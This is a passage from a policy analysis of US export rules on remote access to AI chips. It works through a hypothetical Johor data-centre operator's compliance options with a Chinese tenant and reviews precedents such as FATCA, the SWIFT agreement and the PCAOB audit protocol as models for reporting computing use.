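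The slowdown may not last. Singapore loan bankers told Bloomberg that financing for AI chips in Southeast Asia could slow by six to twelve months, and one source told Mustaffa that up to half of the region's signed future capacity might never be built. But Asia-Pacific borrowers had raised $36.9 billion for data centres in 2026 by 2 December, 45% more than in 2025, according to Dealogic figures cited by Reuters. Most of those deals predate the rule, so the figures reflect earlier demand, not how lenders will behave now.

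### A Johor operator with one large Chinese tenant

Suppose a Malaysian-owned company in Johor has 1,000 H200-class chips. A tenant headquartered in Shenzhen rents 900 of them under a contract with two years left, and Malaysian companies use the other 100. The Johor company also has a small sales office in Shanghai, which it runs as a Chinese subsidiary. The service began before the November rule.

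The tenant's 900 chips come to 900 × 15,824 = 14,241,600 TPP, above the limit of 12,000,000. The operator must therefore get a licence by 17 February 2027 or reduce the service. Since the chips come in servers of eight, it can keep at most 94 servers, or 752 chips, for this tenant without a licence.

The costs below use invented prices. The tenant pays $2 an hour per chip and would pay $2.50 elsewhere, and each chip is worth $30,000. The rent figures assume that chips taken from the tenant go unrented for the full two years. The US fine is twice the value of the 900 chips.

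| Option | Rent lost over two years | Exposure in the United States | Exposure in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 900 chips without a licence | None | Fine of up to $54m; loss of new chips | None for refusing service |
| Keep 900 chips with a licence | None | Breach of licence conditions | Data laws, if records come from Shanghai |
| Cut the tenant to 752 chips | Up to $5.2m | Low, if the count is right | Claim of about $1.3m |
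| End the contract | Up to $31.5m | Low | Claim of about $7.9m; seizure of Shanghai assets |
| Close the Shanghai office and keep 900 chips | Sales the office brings in | Same as the first option | Fewer assets to seize |

The licence is the best result if the operator can get it in time. The rule requires a licence within 90 days, so an application still pending in February may not protect the service. The operator should collect the tenant's documents in Johor and keep the Shanghai staff out of the application, to stay outside Article 36 of China's Data Security Law. If BIS refused the application, it would also know exactly which customer to ask about next.

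Cutting the tenant to 752 chips costs much less than ending the contract and needs no licence under this control. If the tenant accepts the cut in return for a discount, it will have little basis to sue. The operator still has to make sure that the tenant is not renting more of the same site through a reseller, and that no other customer has a Chinese parent whose use BIS might add to the total. The allocation will be smaller for newer equipment, at about 300 of Nvidia's GB200 processors.

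Ending the contract makes sense mainly if the operator cannot trust the tenant's answers or can quickly find other customers. Reuters' lawyer, Purush, warned that an operator that loses a major customer may still owe money for reserved electricity, construction and interest. Ending the contract would also give the tenant its strongest legal case in China. The operator should not expect American law to excuse it there, given the Shanghai court's ruling against the carrier that returned Hikvision's cargo.

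Closing the Shanghai office would reduce what a Chinese court could seize, but it would not solve the American problem, because the tenant would still have 900 chips. In the Nexperia case, the court froze a foreign parent's shares in its Chinese subsidiaries, and a court could find the Johor operator's shares in its Shanghai company just as easily. The office may be worth keeping if it sells small allocations to Chinese customers who stay below the limit.

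The operator's best course is probably to apply for the licence immediately and agree with the tenant that the service will drop to 752 chips on 17 February if BIS has not decided by then. If the licence arrives later, the operator can restore the other 148. Serving all 900 without a licence would be the worst choice, because suppliers need a licence to ship new advanced chips to a Malaysian-owned company, so BIS could stop the company from expanding without fining it.

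### If China issues a prohibition order

So far the Shanghai office's main risk is a lawsuit. If MOFCOM issued an order against the remote access rule, the office would be legally barred from complying with it. The office could apply for an exemption, but the Johor parent could not, and the tenant could still sue the parent in China.

The order would also bind the tenant, a Chinese company. Today the tenant can help the operator apply for a licence or agree to a smaller allocation. If the order covered the whole rule, MOFCOM might treat either step as compliance with a forbidden foreign measure. Agreeing to a reduction to 752 chips, the cheapest solution without a licence, could then become risky for the tenant. Much would depend on the order's wording. The May 2026 order named specific sanctions on five refiners, and an equally narrow order against the chip rule might forbid companies to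 refuse service but leave their paperwork unaffected.

The order would also make it harder to close the office. Before an order, the operator could close it as an ordinary business decision. Afterwards, Chinese officials might see the closure as an attempt to avoid the order, and the tenant could ask a court to freeze the office's assets before the operator finished winding it up.

None of this would give the operator enough reason to defy Washington. Its chips come from the American supply chain, its own government has told it to follow the US rules, and it has only a small office in China. An operator with a large business in China might decide differently once an order made punishment there more likely. For the Johor company, the order would mostly increase the harm it faces for obeying the United States, so it has good reason to reach an agreement with its tenant before MOFCOM acts.

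## Reporting through governments instead of companies

The Johor operator can decide which records to collect and where to keep them, but it cannot change a Chinese law that stops its tenant from sending data to BIS. Governments can deal with such a law by agreeing that a company will report to an authority in its own country, which then passes the information on. The United States has negotiated similar arrangements for bank accounts and payment records, and for audits and exported goods in China.

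### Bank accounts of US taxpayers

Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) in 2010 to find Americans who hid money abroad. According to the US Treasury's *Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act*, foreign financial institutions must tell the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) about accounts held by US taxpayers, or by foreign entities in which US taxpayers have a substantial stake. To do this, a bank must find out who owns its accounts, so FATCA combined a know-your-customer (KYC) duty with a reporting duty. If a bank refused, American payers had to withhold 30% of certain payments to it, such as dividends and interest on US securities.

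Many banks could not lawfully comply with FATCA. Some governments objected that their privacy laws barred banks from reporting directly to American authorities, according to International Tax Review's *US opens FATCA implementation to the world*. In February 2012 the United States and five European governments said they were working on ways to carry out FATCA locally, and that July the Treasury published a model agreement.

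Under a "Model 1" agreement, banks report to their own government, which forwards the information to the IRS. Under "Model 2", banks report to the IRS themselves, with their government's permission. If an account holder withholds consent under Model 2, the bank reports only how many such accounts it has and their total value, and the IRS can then ask the bank's government for details. Nevius notes in *Six more countries sign FATCA agreements with US* that reciprocal Model 1 agreements also oblige the US government to send back similar information about the partner country's residents. In practice the United States sends less than it receives, because it does not report foreigners' account balances.

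The United States has FATCA agreements with 113 jurisdictions, most of them Model 1, according to Seward & Kissel's *New FATCA Agreement with Switzerland*. Switzerland, which began with direct reporting, signed a reciprocal Model 1 agreement in June 2024, though KPMG's *Switzerland* (2026) reports that it will not take effect before 2028. Privacy objections have continued. Belgium's data protection authority ruled in 2023 that sending account data to the IRS breached the GDPR, but a Brussels court annulled the ruling that December. China agreed in substance to a Model 1 agreement in 2014 but had not signed it a decade later.

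### Payment messages from SWIFT

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain payment messages from SWIFT, the Belgian messaging cooperative. SWIFT kept copies of European banks' messages at a centre in the United States, so they were subject to American law. Newspapers revealed the programme in June 2006, and within months Belgium's privacy commission concluded that SWIFT had broken Belgian law by complying with the subpoenas.

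SWIFT then built a data centre in Switzerland and, from the end of 2009, stopped storing messages between European banks in the United States. The Treasury could no longer get them with an ordinary subpoena and needed the EU's consent. The European Parliament rejected the first agreement in February 2010. Under the revised agreement, an EU official would work inside the US Treasury to scrutinise the transfers, and Europol, the EU's police agency, would check that each request was as narrow as possible, according to *EU US sign SWIFT terror finance deal* (2010), a blog summary of a Deutsche Welle report. Agence Europe's *Commission welcomes transatlantic cooperation in terrorist finance tracking* reports that Parliament also insisted that Europol be able to block transfers. The agreement took effect on 1 August 2010 and excludes data on payments within the Single Euro Payments Area.

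European governments received intelligence in return. Agence Europe reports that the programme generated 70,991 leads between 2016 and 2018 and more than 58,000 from 2019 to 2021. It says some of the earlier leads helped investigations into attacks in Stockholm, Barcelona and Turku. The figures do not show how many leads were useful.

Europol has done little to screen American requests. Its data protection supervisors found in 2011 that the requests were too general to assess and that Europol had approved them all. Europol had a reason to approve them, since European police used the results. In 2013, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about US surveillance, the European Parliament voted in favor of suspending the agreement, but the Commission kept it in force.

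### Audits of Chinese companies

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), an American regulator, inspects firms that audit companies with shares on US markets, wherever the auditors are. Most countries had agreed to terms for these inspections since 2002, but China was an outlier, and in 2009 its securities regulator, the CSRC, issued rules that limited American access, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022). A 2019 revision of China's Securities Law went further by barring foreign regulators from gathering evidence directly in China and companies from sending securities documents abroad without approval.

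In 2020 Congress responded with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which bans trading in a company's shares if a foreign government has blocked inspection of its auditor for three consecutive years. Congress shortened the period to two years in December 2022. Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight* (2022) reports that the board's 2021 finding of blocked access affected 15 audit firms with over 160 listed clients, worth about $1.5 trillion in total.

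On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB, the CSRC and China's finance ministry signed a protocol, which they have not published. Davis Polk pieced together its terms from the regulators' statements. Requests for documents go through the CSRC, and Chinese officials take part in interviews. The auditors may not withhold or black out anything, but American inspectors may view some restricted records, including personal data, without taking them away.

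The PCAOB tested the protocol that autumn. The PCAOB (2022) says that more than 30 of its staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong inspecting eight audits by KPMG Huazhen and PricewaterhouseCoopers' Hong Kong firm. They deliberately chose kinds of audit that China had previously withheld, such as those of large state-owned companies. China handed over the requested documents in two batches, on time. On 15 December the board declared that it had complete access.

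The two governments described the same inspections differently. The PCAOB stressed that it had chosen its targets without Chinese input and had direct access to witnesses. In Mondo Visione's *China Securities Regulatory Commission Officials Answered Reporter Question* (2022), a CSRC official said the Americans had obtained papers "through the Chinese regulator", interviewed people with Chinese participation and accepted special treatment of personal data. Both accounts can be accurate, and each let its government tell the public that its own law had been respected. Some sensitive companies had also left the New York Stock Exchange by then. Five state-owned groups, including PetroChina and Sinopec, had announced their departure two weeks before the signing.

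Inspection access continued after the first test. Taipei Times (2023) reported a larger round of inspections covering about a dozen companies. In July 2025, a Hong Kong audit firm and its only partner accepted a permanent bar over work that included the accounts of Luckin Coffee (Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025)).

The agreement has since come under more strain in Washington than in Beijing. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB, and the board's chair warned that China would have to renegotiate the agreement before another agency could take over (Accounting Today, *PCAOB chair fights proposal to shut down audit regulator*). The Senate dropped the proposal, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the board, replaced all but one of the board's members (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Are the Big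 Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?*, 2026).

Two committee chairmen in Congress, John Moolenaar and Rick Scott, complained in a letter that the deal lets Beijing control access to auditors and withhold some kinds of information (Office of Senator Rick Scott, 2025). The PCAOB had reported that the deal does not let Beijing withhold information, and outsiders cannot tell which account is right without the deal's text. In February 2026 the SEC's chair said the PCAOB's new members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, 2026, *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*). Eight months later the PCAOB's chairman watched inspections in Shanghai and met the head of the CSRC. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reported that he was the first head of the board to visit mainland China, and that the American side would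 not lower its inspection standards.

### Checks on goods in China

BIS sends officials to foreign buyers to confirm who they are and whether they still have the goods they bought. In China, these end-use checks depend on MOFCOM, which arranges the visits and accompanies the American officials under a 2004 understanding. By 2022, MOFCOM had allowed no checks for about two years, partly because of the pandemic.

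Under deadlines BIS set in October 2022, a company would go on the Unverified List if BIS could not complete a check within 60 days of requesting it. If another 60 days passed without a check, BIS would begin the process of adding the company to the Entity List (HSF Kramer, *BIS Implements Sweeping New Export Controls Targeting China*, 2022).

The Unverified List is much milder than the Entity List. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022), suppliers cannot use licence exceptions for sales to an unverified company, and must get a signed statement from it even for goods that need no licence. The same rule made a host government's prolonged refusal to cooperate a ground for adding a company to the Entity List, and acknowledged that such circumstances may be outside the company's control. A company that cited its government's ban on inspections in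 its defence would therefore be confirming the ground for listing it.

BIS added 31 Chinese names to the Unverified List that day and removed nine it had managed to check. One of the 31 was Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's leading maker of memory chips. The second deadline passed on 6 December, and later that month BIS put YMTC on the Entity List and removed 27 others from the Unverified List after successful checks, according to *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies*. BIS removed 33 more names in August 2023, 27 of them Chinese, days before the Commerce Secretary visited Beijing.

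The removals are good evidence that the deadlines got MOFCOM to cooperate. YMTC's case is weaker evidence of what happens to companies that miss the deadlines, because BIS also cited the risk that YMTC would pass goods to Huawei. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 31 Including YMTC to Unverified List* (2022) also notes that members of Congress already wanted the company listed. The checks provide little useful information about cloud computing because, like location checks on chips, they do not show who is using a server remotely.

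### Why governments agreed

| Arrangement | Cost of refusing | Authority in the middle | What the other government gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| FATCA, Model 1 | 30% withheld on payments from the United States | Home tax authority | Some data on its own taxpayers |
| SWIFT | Subpoenas until 2009, little afterwards | Europol | Leads on terrorism |
| Audits | Trading ban on over 160 companies | CSRC | Companies kept their American investors |
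| End-use checks | Unverified List, then Entity List | MOFCOM | Companies came off the Unverified List |

In both of its cases, China acted after the United States had set a date for the threatened exclusion. With the SWIFT agreement, by contrast, the United States had lost most of its power to compel disclosure once the messages were in Europe, and the EU agreed largely because it wanted the intelligence. A government can therefore agree without being threatened, but only if it has a strong interest of its own.

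Passing information through a government authority solves the legal problem, because China's data laws allow disclosure to a foreign agency with official approval, and the GDPR and the Data Act accept demands based on an international agreement. But the authority may not scrutinize requests carefully, as Europol's record shows, and it can stop cooperating when relations worsen, as MOFCOM did.

The agreements also limited what information left each country. FATCA covers U.S. taxpayers' accounts, the SWIFT agreement excludes most ordinary euro payments, and PCAOB inspectors can read some Chinese records but not keep them. Banks reporting under FATCA mostly named American taxpayers, whom the Swiss and Dutch governments had little reason to protect. The Chinese government has more reason to protect cloud customers headquartered in China.

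### Proposals for reports on computing power

Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud providers tell BIS or accredited auditors twice a year how much computing each customer used, supported by billing and usage records. Providers would calculate this by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed in use and the time they were active.

Suppose the Johor operator keeps its Shenzhen tenant at 752 H200s and the chips average half their peak speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Over half a year, about 15.8 million seconds, the entry would be:

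752 × 989 trillion × 50% × 15.8 million ≈ 5.9 × 10^24 operations

The report would contain a company's name and one number. It would not directly reveal anything about the tenant's data or models. The figure is about 6% of the 10^26 threshold in the 2023 executive order. Avellar and Grunewald add that providers would probably need to share information with each other, since a customer could spread its work among several of them. This sharing would close the gap in the November rule that lets a Chinese company use many unlinked data centres.

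Other proposals give governments a larger role. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that states register advanced chips by unique number and share limited, aggregated information about data centres and large cloud jobs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have chipmakers report production and sales to an international body. Surprise audits would compare the register with factory, customs and shipping records. These schemes would track who buys chips but not who rents them.

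The audit protocol is the best evidence that such a channel could work with China. Beijing had treated audit papers as a matter of sovereignty for more than a decade, then let American inspectors read them within two years of a credible threat. Chinese companies that rent chips abroad could gain from reporting, because a licence that depends on reports is better for them than a refusal. An agreement would also settle whether a Chinese H200 buyer breaks Article 36 of the Data Security Law when its customer list reaches BIS.

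### China as the authority in the middle

The main difficulty is that the government checking the reports would be the rival that the chip controls are meant to restrain. The IRS can compare a foreign bank's report with the taxpayer's own return, and the PCAOB reads auditors' working papers itself. If MOFCOM collected usage figures from Chinese data centres and forwarded them to BIS, BIS would have little to compare them with.

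*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that a register with only high-level information about workloads could probably be falsified, because an operator can make one large job look like several small ones. It also considers KYC rules unlikely to be usable in international verification. A government could also hide a military project by leaving it out of the register.

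The information also has military value, even as a single number. American intelligence could use a list of Chinese customers and their computing use to see which laboratories were growing fastest and where they depended on foreign chips. BIS could use the same list to choose companies for the Entity List. China would probably want equivalent figures on American laboratories, which no US administration is likely to give. FATCA has lasted despite an unequal exchange of information, but it did not require either side to describe its strategic industries to an adversary.

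The threat of exclusion may also be weaker for chips than it was for audits. Chinese companies could not quickly replace investors in New York, but Beijing supports domestic chips, so losing access to foreign ones would partly serve its own goal.

The two governments have agreed on little that would help. At their Washington summit in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi approved a channel for handling AI incidents and a November dialogue on AI, and a Board of Trade began work on selected trade issues (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). Most of the tariff cuts they discussed concern non-sensitive goods such as farm products and holiday decorations, which suggests chips would be a hard subject for the board. The leaders also settled on "super intelligence" as a name for AI (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).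 After they met again in Shenzhen, the US government said both leaders believed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, but neither side explained how that would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

Governments use an incident channel only after something has gone wrong. It could still be a useful start, because officials who learn to exchange short factual notices about accidents could later exchange totals of computing power. The audit protocol also built on more limited arrangements from the 2010s.

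### A host country as the authority in the middle

Malaysia or Singapore could take on this reporting role more easily than China. Their data centres hold the records, their governments want American chips, and neither is a military rival of the United States. Malaysia already has part of the system in place. Since July 2025 it has required companies to notify the government at least 30 days before exporting or transshipping high-performance AI chips of US origin. Singapore's talks with Washington about "trusted access" could produce something similar.

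A workable design could borrow from FATCA's Model 2. Data centres would give their national regulator each large customer's name, parent company and computing use. The regulator would send totals to BIS, grouped by the country of the customers' headquarters, and BIS could ask for names in specific cases, such as a customer near the threshold at several sites. In exchange, BIS could drop the separate licence requirement for shipments to the regulator's country. The totals would reveal much less about individual Chinese laboratories than a customer list would, and the regulator would still have the names it needed to add up a customer's use across operators.

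Such a scheme would also improve the operator's position in court. If a Malaysian law required the Johor company to report its tenant, the tenant could hardly sue in Malaysia for breach of confidence. The operator could still be sued in China under Article 12 of the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, because a judge might see reporting under the Malaysian law as helping to implement the American rule. But the tenant could prove little loss from the report unless BIS used it to cut the tenant off.

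The host government would have its own reasons to be lenient. Malaysia's regulator might be slow to question a low figure from a site that depends on a large Chinese tenant. BIS would need some way to check the reports, such as joint visits or comparing the reported figures with the site's power use and the number of chips it bought.

Recent U.S. deals with friendly governments have relied more on direct reporting by companies. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates promised to align its national security rules with those of the United States and to protect American technology from diversion. That November the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips to each of two companies, G42 of the UAE and Humain of Saudi Arabia, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. No local law prevented this, because both governments wanted the chips and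 backed the companies.

In November 2026 the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to a Financial Times report cited in EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). Such a group could agree on one reporting form and one threshold, which would make it harder for a customer to move to the least demanding country. But common rules would also give China a single, clearly foreign measure to name in a prohibition order. Separate national laws on data centre customers, each with its own local purpose, would be harder to condemn as American jurisdiction abroad.
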